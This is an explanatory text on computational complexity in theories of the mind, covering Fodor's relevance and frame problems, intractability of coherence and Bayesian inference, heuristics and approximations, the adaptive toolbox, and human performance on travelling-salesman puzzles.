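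Fodor divided the mind into modules and central systems. A module does one job, such as recognising shapes or analysing the grammar of a sentence, and uses only a small store of information. People who know that the two lines in an optical illusion are equal still see one as longer, because the visual module can't use what they know. This isolation keeps the amount of computation the module needs small. The central systems combine information from all the senses, form beliefs and make plans, and Fodor thought they could not work in isolation.

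One reason for Fodor's claim is that anything a person knows may bear on anything else. Fodor called reasoning with this property "isotropic". van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the example of a chess player who works out why an opponent has left the room angrily, and later draws on the episode when writing a novel. The other reason is that some properties of a belief, which Fodor called "Quinean" after the philosopher W. V. Quine, depend on the person's whole set of beliefs. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, lists simplicity, relevance, strength and centrality among them.

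Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The symbol for the thought has the same form in both cases, so a process that examines only that symbol cannot determine how much the thought complicates the plan. It must also examine other beliefs. Checking all of them takes too long, but a process that checks only a small fixed selection will sometimes miss the one that matters.

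### The frame problem

Fodor connected this difficulty with the frame problem, which AI researchers encountered in the 1960s when they tried to make programs reason about actions. The problem is how a reasoner knows what an action leaves unchanged.

Suppose someone carries a mug of tea from the kitchen to a desk. The tea moves with the mug, but the walls stay the same colour and the dentist's appointment is still on Thursday. People don't have to think about any of this. But a program that works by strict logical deduction can't assume it, because "the mug is on the desk" does not imply that the walls kept their colour. With 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of action, a programmer who wrote a separate rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged would need close to 100,000 rules.

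A default rule that everything stays the same unless something changes it removes most of that work. But the program still has to determine what the action changes, and that depends on what else is true. Putting the mug on the desk matters if the desk wobbles, a cat sleeps there, or the only signed copy of a contract is lying on it. Nobody could list all such circumstances in advance. Fodor was interested in this wider problem of finding the few facts that matter without going through all the others.

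### The cost of combinations

Going through beliefs one at a time is easy by the standards of complexity theory, because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs, and a brain could examine many of them at once. The number of steps explodes only when beliefs have to be considered in combination.

Consistency is the clearest case. Take the beliefs that the library opens every Tuesday, that today is Tuesday, and that the library is shut today. Any two of them could be true together, but all three could not. A reasoner who compared beliefs in pairs would never notice the conflict. Larger groups can conflict in the same way even when every smaller group within them is consistent, and the number of groups grows very quickly:

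| Beliefs | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Each new belief roughly doubles the last column. The reasoner could avoid listing groups by testing the whole set at once, since every part of a consistent set is consistent. But the obvious test is a truth table, which also grows exponentially. Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even that computer would need longer than the age of the universe to check a table for 138 independent statements. Because the general problem is NP-hard, no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP.

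That theorem is about logical consistency, and Fodor offered no theorem about the reasoning he described. To prove one, he would have had to define a function that takes a set of beliefs and a new observation and returns a revised set of beliefs. He would also have needed evidence that people compute this function correctly on large inputs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, cites 1988 work by Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith for the claim that the frame problem is intractable in general, but adds that nobody claims people always solve the exact problem. He therefore classes Fodor's argument among arguments that human-level performance "may be" intractable, which he treats as conjecture or intuition.

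A property can depend on the whole set of beliefs and still be tractable to compute. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's theory of coherence, whether a juror should accept a claim can depend on every other claim in the case, yet the computation is fast when few claims are contested. To show that everyday reasoning is intractable, someone would have to show that everyday beliefs lack any structure that makes the computation fast.

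### Global properties and local steps

Fodor's 2000 book also contains an argument that does not depend on how much computation reasoning requires. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, point out that critics often confuse this globality problem with the relevance problem. The relevance problem is that finding the right beliefs may take too long. The globality problem is that classical computation may be unable to respond to properties such as simplicity, however much time it has. If the globality argument worked, it would refute the classical theory even if P equalled NP.

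Fodor reasoned that a belief's simplicity, meaning whatever determines how much it complicates a given plan, affects how people think. On the classical theory, only a symbol's form can affect thinking. Because that form is the same in every plan, the belief should complicate every plan by the same amount. It doesn't, so Fodor concluded that the classical theory is false.

Ludwig and Schneider agree that a symbol's form has to stay the same. If the symbol for "no wind tomorrow" changed from one plan to the next, the theory could no longer explain how that belief affects people's thinking in general. But they deny that a constant form must have a constant effect. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon hardly changes its size, whereas adding the same gram to a star on the brink of collapse may change its size enormously. The gram adds the same mass each time, and the results differ because of what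 is already there.

Fodor himself drew this distinction for a different case. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text with an odd number of words makes the number even, and adding it to an even text makes the number odd. He concluded that the sentence always contributes the same thing, three words, and that only the result depends on the rest of the text. He denied that simplicity works this way, because a thought does not add the same degree of complexity to every theory. But the added complexity is also a result, like the change from odd to even, while the form of the thought stays constant.

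Fodor might have assumed that complexity adds up like weight, so that a complex belief always makes a plan more complex. Ludwig and Schneider answer with a counterexample in which a shape's complexity is its number of sides. Adding a small square to an L-shaped figure reduces the number of sides from six to four if the square fills the notch, but can increase it if the square is placed elsewhere.

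A simple program can treat the missing wind as Fodor says people do. Suppose each plan is a list of steps, each with a list of requirements. The program compares "no wind" with every requirement. It finds "wind" in the sailing plan and has to add a step, such as hiring a boat with an engine, but it finds no match in the driving plan and leaves that plan unchanged. Each comparison uses only the form of two symbols, yet the outcome depends on the whole plan.

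Fodor considered a looser theory, in which a symbol's relations to other symbols could affect how the mind processes it. He objected that this was no longer classical computation, which works on the internal structure of symbols. Ludwig and Schneider reply that they don't need the looser theory, because the gram's mass is not a relation to the star, even though its effect depends on the star.

They don't claim to have proved the classical theory. They consider it an empirical question whether fixed properties of beliefs can explain all of thinking. They expect the answer to be yes, because science has never yet had to accept a basic law about a purely relational property. Kepler's laws, for example, are about planets but follow from deeper laws that do not mention planets.

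The globality argument therefore fails as a proof, but the relevance problem remains. The program was quick because someone had already listed wind as a requirement for sailing, whereas a person may have to make a connection that nobody has listed.

### What people overlook

The relevance problem is serious only if people are good at finding what is relevant. Fodor took science as his model of how people form beliefs, and in science a fact from one field can overturn a theory in another. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that science is a poor model for one person's thinking. Scientists work together, keep written records and may take years or centuries to change their minds, while someone thinking alone often has only a few seconds and no notes.

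People sometimes miss connections among their own beliefs. Someone may know that Monday is a public holiday and that banks close on public holidays, yet walk to the bank on Monday. A theory on which people always found the relevant belief would predict fewer such mistakes than people make. In *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance*, Samuels (2010) argues that some relevance problems threaten the classical theory only if one makes highly implausible assumptions about what people can do.

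Other critics trace Fodor's mistake to an impossible standard of rationality. Dietrich and Fields argue that his division of the mind commits him to an ideal of rationality that conflicts with computationalism, and that his use of the frame problem shows this conflict most clearly. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* likewise argues that he relies on a principle of rationality nobody could satisfy, and recommends replacing it with an achievable one.

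These objections defeat the claim that people perfectly search everything they know. A smaller puzzle remains, because people find relevant facts far more often than they would by luck. Most people who see a mug next to a sleeping cat think of moving the mug, although they know many other things about mugs and cats. Samuels, who defends the classical theory, still counts this among the objections that genuinely concern its supporters. People can't be surveying all their beliefs, so they must use some process that takes less computation, and supporters of the theory have to say what it is.

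### How memory is organised

The way memory is organized may explain much of how the mind finds relevant information quickly. A Turing machine reads its memory, a long tape, one square at a time, so it must pass everything in between to reach a distant item. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker replies to Fodor that he never claimed the mind had this architecture, and that the practical limits of Turing machines are therefore irrelevant. Samuels notes that classical models almost always assume a memory in which a process can go directly to an item by its address. Even a simple alphabetical index lets a computer find one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons, since each comparison halves the number of entries left.

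Carruthers suggests that people look up beliefs by their content. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous can search for what they already believe about buffaloes and about harmless things, and check whether the two overlap. If 50 of their million beliefs are about buffaloes and 200 are about harmless things, they need to examine only 250. Specialised systems can meanwhile draw inferences from the new sentence, and each inference provides new terms to search for.

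This search takes little computation, but it can miss relevant memories. A traveller may remember children riding on the large grey animals that pulled ploughs in a village, without having learned that they were buffaloes. A search for "buffalo" will not bring back that memory. Carruthers claims only a "fair approximation" to a full consistency check, which is probably all that people achieve.

Some connections that seem mysterious are easy to explain this way. Ludwig and Schneider illustrate isotropy with a person who is reminded of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony by cold weather, because it was cold when they first heard it. Making that connection doesn't require a search through everything the person knows, since memory could have stored the link when the two experiences occurred together. Connections that nobody has made before are harder to explain. The traveller can discover that the grey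 animals were buffaloes only by noticing a resemblance, and an index of existing links does not explain how the traveller notices it.

An index also doesn't reduce the number of combinations. It cuts the time needed to find any one belief, but a mind that had to test every group of beliefs would still face the exponential growth shown in the table. To avoid that growth, one has to assume that people consider only a few combinations.

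### When to stop looking

Carruthers's proposal for limiting the search comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of how people understand what others say. On this theory, a listener begins with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily and draws conclusions from it. If the conclusions are informative enough to justify the effort, the listener stops; otherwise, they try the next interpretation. The listener therefore doesn't have to compare all the possible meanings or work out everything that follows from each.

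Carruthers thinks people could choose between explanations in much the same way. They would state a possible explanation in inner speech and assess it as if another person had told them. People already prefer interpretations that are simple to process and yield a lot of information, and these preferences roughly match two marks of a good explanation, simplicity and breadth. A hunter who wonders which animal left a scuff mark would then need no separate faculty for weighing hypotheses against everything known about animals.

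Evolutionary psychologists had argued that the whole mind consists of modules, partly because only modules would be fast enough. Fodor accepted that computation is tractable only in modules. But since he thought people reason globally, he concluded that computation could not explain that reasoning. He also objected that deciding which module should handle each situation would itself take general reasoning.

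Carruthers answers by distinguishing what a module can receive from what it can consult. A spellchecker accepts any text but looks words up only in its dictionary. Similarly, the language system could send every sentence to all the modules at once, with no need to sort the sentences first, and each module could respond using its own small store of information.

In 2000, Fodor objected to proposals based on shortcuts, arguing that choosing the right shortcut often requires judging what is relevant, which is the ability the shortcut was supposed to explain. This objection is strong if people choose a shortcut for each new problem, but weaker if they always start from whatever comes to mind first, because then there is no choice to make. Evolution and learning could have shaped that habit without anyone judging whether it suited the case.

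However, Carruthers's account depends heavily on which ideas come to mind first. If the right idea is usually among the first few, the search is short, but then most of what needs explaining is how it got there. He gives no algorithm and no bound on its running time, and he says that a full solution would require a worked-out computational model of the mind. So neither he nor Fodor has proved a theorem. Carruthers describes a process that looks computationally feasible, but whether such approximations are guaranteed to be both fast and accurate is a separate question.

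### Fodor's argument as a record of failure

Fodor sometimes presented his case as a lesson from experience. Replying to Pinker in 2005, he described his book as "a diagnosis of a pattern of failures", a remark that Ludwig and Schneider quote. They answer that, whatever Fodor said about the book as a whole, the globality argument has the form of a deduction from supposedly obvious premises. They accept that past failures could count as evidence for the relevance problem, but not as a reason to give up. Fodor remained pessimistic, and wrote in *How the mind works* (2006) that one could see the history of cognitive science as largely the discovery of how much about thinking nobody knew.

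Fodor's argument from past failures loses force if later attempts succeed. Guerzhoy applies the argument to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These programs run on ordinary computers and answer questions on almost any subject within seconds, so a feasible computation can pick out much of what is relevant from a very large body of information. Fodor had expected neural networks to do no better than classical systems at this kind of reasoning.

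Fodor's narrower claim, that the classical theory cannot explain how people determine what is relevant, could still be right. Language models make it much harder to argue that determining relevance takes too much computation for any computer. But they are neural networks, not the systems of explicit rules and symbols that the classical theory describes, and they may not find relevant information the way people do.

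## Whether shortcuts and approximations rescue an intractable theory of thinking

When someone proves that a theory of thinking is NP-hard, its supporters usually reply that people don't compute the function exactly. People may instead use a heuristic, a quick procedure that often but not always gives the right answer, or settle for an answer close to the right one. Paul Thagard said this of his theory of coherence, Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner of theories of analogy, and Nick Chater and colleagues of probabilistic models. Using such shortcuts is also standard advice for engineers, who need a usable timetable more than a perfect one. But psychologists have to explain how people do the task, not just get it done.

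### Heuristics as explanations

van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a heuristic can't explain how people compute an intractable function, because it doesn't compute that function. By definition, its output differs from the function's on at least some inputs. On those inputs the theory and the heuristic make different predictions, and no experiment can confirm both.

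In the example of the money missing from the office safe, the juror accepts that someone used a key. Blaming only the manager then scores 7 for coherence, and blaming only the cashier scores 6. Suppose jurors start by accepting both accusations, which scores 5, and then reverse one judgement at a time whenever that raises the score. A juror who considers the manager first rejects that accusation and reaches 6. No single reversal now helps, because accepting the accusation again gives 5 and rejecting the one against the cashier as well gives 0. This juror therefore blames the cashier, although the theory of coherence implies that jurors blame the manager. If real jurors blame the cashier, the theory is wrong, and if they blame the manager, they aren't using this heuristic.

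If P ≠ NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must give wrong answers in some cases, because one that made no errors would be a fast exact algorithm for the problem. Supporters often answer that their heuristic has been right in every case they tried, but its errors would then be in cases they have not tried.

The number of errors also can't be finite. If it were, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. This program would be fast and exact, so P would equal NP. But this matters little for psychology, because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of the inputs of each size, and they could all lie among inputs larger than anyone will ever meet.

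A psychologist who takes that position is claiming that only some inputs are relevant. Van Rooij and colleagues reply, as they do to the worst-case objection, that this changes the theory and that someone must describe the restriction. Without that description, "relevant" may come to mean whichever inputs the heuristic happens to get right.

Chater and Thagard suggest that a heuristic's output, even when wrong, is close to the right answer. Van Rooij and colleagues take "close" to mean that the two answers resemble each other, so for coherence, the heuristic's division of the propositions would differ from the best one on only a few propositions. Suppose a fast method always came within three propositions of the best division of 100. There are only 166,750 ways to change one, two or three of them, so a computer could try them all and keep the division with the highest score, which would be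 the best one. This extra search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of differences. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method can always come within three propositions of the best division, or within any other fixed number, on networks of every size.

Some researchers conclude that intractable functions can't be tractably approximated. This is too broad, because their proof doesn't cover approximations that only need to come close to the best score. A reasoner can accept or reject propositions one at a time, each time choosing the option that satisfies more of the weight linking the proposition to those already decided. This method always satisfies at least half the total weight. But a close score may be of little use to a psychologist who wants to predict verdicts, since a juror can score 6 out of a possible 7 points and still blame the wrong person.

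A last reply is that a set of heuristics may succeed where one fails, as in the minds made of many modules or simple rules that Peter Carruthers and Gerd Gigerenzer describe. Suppose that on every input at least one of 20 fast heuristics is right. Running all 20 is still fast, but the mind must also pick out the right output, and a fast way of doing that would again give a fast exact algorithm. For coherence, picking is easy because the right output is the one with the highest score, so no such set of 20 can exist if maximizing coherence is intractable.

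### Changing the theory

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the theory instead. One way is to start from a plausible heuristic and adopt the function it computes as the new theory. The heuristic is then an exact algorithm for that function, and experiments can test whether the function describes what people do.

Weakening a theory of thinking does not always make it tractable. Christopher Cherniak and Gigerenzer both thought that lower standards would make thinking feasible. Cherniak proposed that a rational person need only draw some of the sound inferences available, and Gigerenzer that decisions need only be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues tested the idea on SAT, the version of 3-SAT that allows clauses of any length. Under standard assumptions, SAT stays intractable even if the answer only has to be right more often than a random guess, as long as the advantage over guessing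 is not vanishingly small. It also stays intractable if the reasoner only has to satisfy some chosen number of clauses, because that number may be high.

Restricting the inputs can help more. If every clause has at most two literals, SAT is easy, even though the answer must still be perfect. The related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible stays hard when clauses are short, but becomes easy if the target number of satisfied clauses is also low. Requiring a perfect or optimal answer therefore does not by itself make a problem hard, and a theorist who proposes a weaker standard still has to prove that it is tractable.

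### Finding the most probable explanation

Bayesian models treat thinking as updating probabilities in light of evidence. They often represent a person's knowledge as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows typically run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values.

Suppose a lamp doesn't come on. Before anyone tried it, there was a 5% chance that the bulb had blown and a 1% chance of a power cut. The two are independent, and nothing else can stop the lamp. The probability of a blown bulb alone was therefore 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, of a power cut alone 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and of both together 0.0005. Dividing each by their sum gives 83%, 16% and about 1%, so the most probable explanation is a blown bulb and no power cut. With 30 possible causes instead of two, there would be more than a billion combinations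 instead of four.

The general problem, called Most Probable Explanation, is to take a network, a set of observations and a set of hypotheses, and find the assignment of true or false to all the hypotheses that is most probable given the observations. The computer scientist Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij warned psychologists in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximation does not remove the difficulty. They relied on existing proofs that approximation is NP-hard, whether it means finding an answer with close to the highest possible probability or finding one whose probability reaches a fixed value q, for any q between 0 and 1. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) distinguished further senses of approximation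 for a more general version of the problem, in which some variables are neither observed nor in need of explanation.

| Sense of "approximate" | What the method must find | Result for unrestricted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the best | NP-hard for every factor |
| Threshold | An explanation with probability at least q | NP-hard for every q between 0 and 1 |
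| Structure | An explanation that resembles the best one | NP-hard even to guarantee one variable right |
| Rank | One of the m most probable explanations | NP-hard for every fixed m |
| Expectation | The best explanation, with a limited chance of error | Intractable unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly |

Even in the lamp example, an explanation can be a good approximation in one of these senses and a poor one in another. The second most probable explanation, a power cut with the bulb intact, is wrong about both causes. The explanation that the power was cut and the bulb also blew is right about the bulb but has a probability of only 1%. A claim that the mind "approximates" Bayesian reasoning is therefore incomplete until someone says in which sense.

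Psychologists who run such models on computers often find that approximate methods are fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the choice of inputs. The programs do well on networks with some helpful structure, but the theory as stated covers every possible network.

One helpful structure is low tree-width, which roughly means that the network can be broken into small overlapping clusters of variables connected like a tree. If 100 yes-or-no variables fall into clusters of at most five, each cluster has at most 32 combinations. An algorithm can then pass results from cluster to cluster and consider only a few thousand combinations instead of 10^30. This makes Most Probable Explanation tractable even when the answer has to be exact, if each variable has only a few possible values. Kwisthout's more general problem can remain NP-hard even on very simple networks, and solving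 it exactly in a tractable way also requires the best explanation to be highly probable.

Approximation by expectation can succeed even when tree-width is high. Suppose a reasoner can draw explanations according to their probabilities. If the best explanation has a probability of 60%, that explanation will make up more than half of 100 draws about 97% of the time. If its probability is one in a million, 100 draws will almost certainly miss it. Kwisthout proved that, under some further conditions, this kind of approximation is tractable when the best explanation has a high probability.

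Psychologists can treat these restrictions as hypotheses to test. In *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, van Rooij (2018) recommends checking whether a restriction holds in real life, then testing in the laboratory whether people's performance breaks down when it doesn't hold. Under a Bayesian theory limited to low tree-width, an experimenter should expect people to struggle when many causes interact at once, even if the total number of causes stays the same.

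### The adaptive toolbox

Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain thinking without any Bayesian calculation. They hold that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of rules that are fast, because they need few steps, and frugal, because they ignore most of the available information. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a doctor who classes a patient as high or low risk by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. People and dogs catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating a trajectory.

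The objection to heuristics as explanations doesn't apply to Gigerenzer's rules, because he does not claim that they compute the function of an ideal reasoner. In *Why Heuristics Work*, he describes studying the toolbox as investigating which rules people use and in which environments each one succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this revises the theory, but they note that he has not fully specified the function that replaces the old one.

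Each rule takes little computation to use, but something had to find a set of rules that suits the world. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) defines this task precisely. A situation is a list of events that are present or absent. A rule checks events in a fixed order and gives the action attached to the first check that succeeds, or a default action if none does. A toolbox is a set of such rules, plus a selector of the same form that chooses between them. Its score is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a minimum score in a given environment.

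With 40 events and ten actions, there are about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. A large number of options doesn't by itself make a search hard, so Rich and colleagues also prove that the task is NP-hard. They do this by translating another problem into the toolbox task, that of choosing a small committee of guests such that every other guest knows at least one member.

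A simple version of the translation gives each guest a situation and an event. A guest's event occurs in their own situation and in the situations of everyone they know, and the right action in all these situations is to speak. In one extra situation, no event occurs and the right action is to stay silent. A single rule with ten checks can be right every time only if, for each guest, it checks for that guest's event or the event of someone they know. The ten guests whose events it checks for therefore form a committee of ten, so a fast way of finding good rules would also find committees fast.

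The published proof shows that the task stays NP-hard for any fixed minimum score above zero, however low, and also when there are only two actions or only one rule in the toolbox. Knowing in advance that a good toolbox exists doesn't help. If a fast method always found one in such cases, a computer could run it on any environment and check the result, and a failure would show that no good toolbox existed.

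Slow change in the environment does not make finding a good toolbox tractable either. If there were a fast way to repair a good toolbox after each small change, one could start with a trivial environment, add one event, action or situation at a time, and quickly reach a good toolbox for any environment. A small change in the environment can require an extensive rearrangement of the rules, so a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

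In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues had earlier simulated the evolution of toolboxes. In their baseline condition, none of the 20 populations survived, and the average score was 0.028, far below the 0.5 they required for rationality. They also calculated that a random process would take roughly ten million years to produce one toolbox with a score of 0.5 in an environment of 10 events and 50 actions. This figure is weak evidence against evolution as the source of such toolboxes, because the calculation treats each generation as a new random draw, whereas natural selection can build on partial successes. The hardness proof is stronger evidence because it applies to any fast process, including gradual selection.

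### What supporters of the toolbox can reply

Peter Todd and Gigerenzer had discussed where the rules come from long before these proofs. As Stearns and Dreher (2016) summarise their answer in *Todd and Gigerenzer precis of simple heuristics that make us smart*, some rules may be innate because selection favoured animals born with them, while people learn others from experience or from one another. People may also learn to use an old rule in a new way. *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox* provides some evidence of such learning from two experiments, in which participants learned some of the facts about cues that the rules need to check the cues in a good sequence. The theorem applies whether rules are innate or learned, because it makes no assumption about whether evolution, learning or culture does the searching.

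A supporter could also say that humans were lucky. Rich and colleagues object that luck is not an explanation. Someone who sees a coin land tails 100 times in a row should suspect the coin, and someone who finds a well-adapted mind should look for a feature of the world that made it likely. The environment also keeps changing, so humans would have had to be lucky repeatedly.

The objection is fair, but the theorem is about methods that succeed in every environment that has a good toolbox. Evolution had to succeed only in the environments that existed, and these may have been easy. Rich and colleagues accept this. They say their results make the toolbox theory incomplete, not false, and that its supporters should look for the features of real environments that make good rules easy to find. They add that successful examples don't settle the matter, because researchers chose both the tasks and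 the environments.

*More Thumbs Than Rules*, a 2022 article, raises a different doubt about the evolutionary story. Doctors can predict heart attacks with a simple rule, but on a strict evolutionary account that rule would have to be a gradual refinement of older ones. The article raises the question of whether human rationality is instead an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Evolution would then have had to produce fewer rules, but people would still have to find the new uses.

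In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and two colleagues extended the argument to minds made entirely of specialised modules and minds that make the best use of limited resources. Finding a design that performs well enough is NP-hard for both kinds of mind. Finding a classically rational mind is easy, because a short, fixed program can search through all the options and choose the best, but that program would be far too slow to use. Classical theories therefore leave the hard computation to the individual, who has only seconds, while the other theories leave it to evolution. Evolution has had millions of years, but the extra time is not enough by itself because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

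### Making the best use of limited resources

Theories of "resource rationality" include the cost of thinking in the definition of a good decision. In a simple form, the best way of thinking is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the decision − cost of the thinking.

*Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) describes such theories as constrained optimization, in which an agent weighs expected benefit against drawbacks such as the effort of deliberating or departing from a habit. Critics object that working out the best compromise is even harder than the original problem. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed the approach, reply that people don't work it out. The two believe that evolution has already produced a good mechanism for most decisions. Rich and her colleagues applied their 2020 theorem to this claim.

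Recent studies look at how people divide their effort within a task. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) links the time players spend on a move to the value of further thought. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) describes several ways to shorten a search, such as dropping a line of play as soon as it looks bad, following only a few promising routes, or looking only a certain number of steps ahead. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025), simulations showed when it helps to consider only a few of many possible actions. Favouring actions that are good in most situations reliably helped agents whose choices depended little on the details of the situation.

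People may also learn which method to use. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied games in which a listener works out which object an ambiguous message refers to. In the study's model, listeners try different strategies and come to favour those that bring success for little effort. The experiment partly supported the model, and the study concludes that differences in persistence may explain some of the differences in people's performance. Such learning takes little computation when there are only a few strategies to try. But it doesn't explain where a good set of strategies comes from, and Rich and colleagues proved that finding one is hard.

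Sampling models, in which the brain estimates probabilities from a small number of imagined or remembered cases, come closest to what the critics ask for. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) argues that the result is roughly Bayesian but has predictable biases. A short run of samples depends on where it started, which may explain why an arbitrary first number influences people's estimates. A sensible reasoner also allows for how small the sample is. If something happened in two samples out of two, a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimated probability of 3/4 instead of 1.

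This correction pulls estimates towards 50%, and more strongly when there are fewer samples. It may help explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose an event has a probability of 10%, and the event together with a further detail has a probability of 5%. If a person draws ten samples for the event alone but only four for the event with the detail, the corrected estimates average about 17% and 20%, so on average the person rates the less probable case higher.

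A model like this predicts the errors rather than treating them as failures to compute the Bayesian answer. Its function therefore already differs from the intractable one, and the inconsistency that van Rooij and colleagues found in appeals to heuristics does not arise. Its supporters still have to show that drawing the samples takes little computation. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that approximating Bayesian inference by sampling is also intractable in general. The hardness results are no objection if supporters claim only that people's judgements are what a few easily computed samples would produce. But supporters who also claim that these judgements come close to the Bayesian ideal across the full range of everyday problems need to explain what makes those problems easier than the general case.

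## How people perform on NP-hard puzzles

Psychologists who model how people form beliefs can't be sure which function people are computing. With a puzzle, the experimenter sets the problem and a computer can find the right answer for comparison. Several research groups have therefore given people small instances of NP-hard problems. Participants often do very well within a minute or two, and some writers have taken this as a sign that people can do what complexity theory says no efficient procedure can.

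### Drawing short tours

In the travelling salesman problem, a traveller must visit every point on a map once and return to the start by the shortest route. With n points there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, since the starting point and the direction make no difference. A map with 10 points has 181,440 tours, and one with 20 has about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a thousand tours a second would take about three minutes to check every tour of 10 points and about two million years for 20.

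In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave 45 people maps of 10 points and 20 people maps of 20 points. They drew their tours by hand, with up to five minutes for each map. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) compares the results with three simple computer methods. The nearest-neighbour method always goes to the closest unvisited point. The other two begin with a loop around the outermost points, like a rubber band stretched around pegs, and pull it inwards to include the interior points one at a time. One adds whichever point lengthens the loop least, and the other adds the point that makes the widest angle with the loop.

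| Length above the shortest tour | 10 points, average | 10 points, best | 20 points, average | 20 points, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.0% | 1.9% | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| Rubber band, least added length | – | 0.9% | – | 4.1% |
| Rubber band, widest angle | – | 4.3% | – | 11.0% |

The figures for the best tours somewhat overstate how well people perform, because they are based on the best of 45 or 20 attempts at each map, while a rubber-band method usually produces only one tour. The averages are a fairer comparison, and people still clearly beat the nearest-neighbour method on average.

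The shortest tour on a flat map always visits the outermost points in order around the edge and never crosses itself. MacGregor and Ormerod found that 449 of 455 human tours visited those points in order, and only 11 crossed themselves. They found that a map's difficulty depended on how many points lay inside the outer loop, not on the total number. This makes mathematical sense, since a map without interior points is trivial and the traveling salesman problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of interior points. But *Planning Your Route*, a study of where people start their tours, cites an experiment by Vickers and colleagues in which people did worse when more of the points lay on the outer loop. Which layouts people find hard is therefore still unsettled.

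MacGregor and colleagues turned these observations into a procedure. It draws the outer loop, picks a random starting point and direction, and works around the loop, adding an interior point only if no other part of the loop is closer to it. It runs in polynomial time but does not guarantee the shortest tour. On maps of 10 to 100 points, its best tours differed in length from the best human tours by at most 3.5% on average. An efficient procedure can therefore do about as well as people.

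The time people take is also unremarkable, because their tours are not always the shortest possible. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) used maps of 10 to 120 points, in steps of 10, and found that solution time rose in proportion to the number of points, or nearly in proportion. This would be astonishing if people always found the shortest tour.

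The skill also depends heavily on being able to see the distances. In *Investigating the role of the visual system*, Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019) tested 91 students on 30 maps of 50 points. With ordinary distances, the first group's tours averaged 12.6% longer than the shortest. A second group saw maps with half the points red and half blue, and travel between colours counted as twice the distance on the screen. By that measure, their tours averaged 20.7% longer than the shortest. A third group saw the coloured maps with ordinary distances and averaged 12.7%, so the colours themselves did not cause the second group's worse result. A general ability to solve NP-hard problems should have worked with either kind of distance.

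### Near the shortest is not the shortest

Finding the shortest tour on every map is NP-hard, but finding one that is only a few per cent longer is easier. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour for points on a plane. So even if people always came within 5% on maps of every size, the theory would not rule that out.

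Pantsar (2019), in *Cognitive and Computational Complexity*, warns against confusing very good solutions with exact ones, and adds that some experiments suggest people's tours in the travelling salesman problem are often not even close to the shortest. People's average error was 3.8% with 10 points, 6.3% with 20 and 12.6% with 50. These figures come from different experiments, so the trend is only rough, but we would not expect it from people who could find exact solutions.

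Computers can also solve much larger instances exactly. In 1986 a computer found the shortest tour of 2,392 cities in 27 hours, and Sajedinia and colleagues used a freely available program to find the shortest tour on every map in their study. As far as anyone knows, exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, but a map of 50 points is too small for that to matter.

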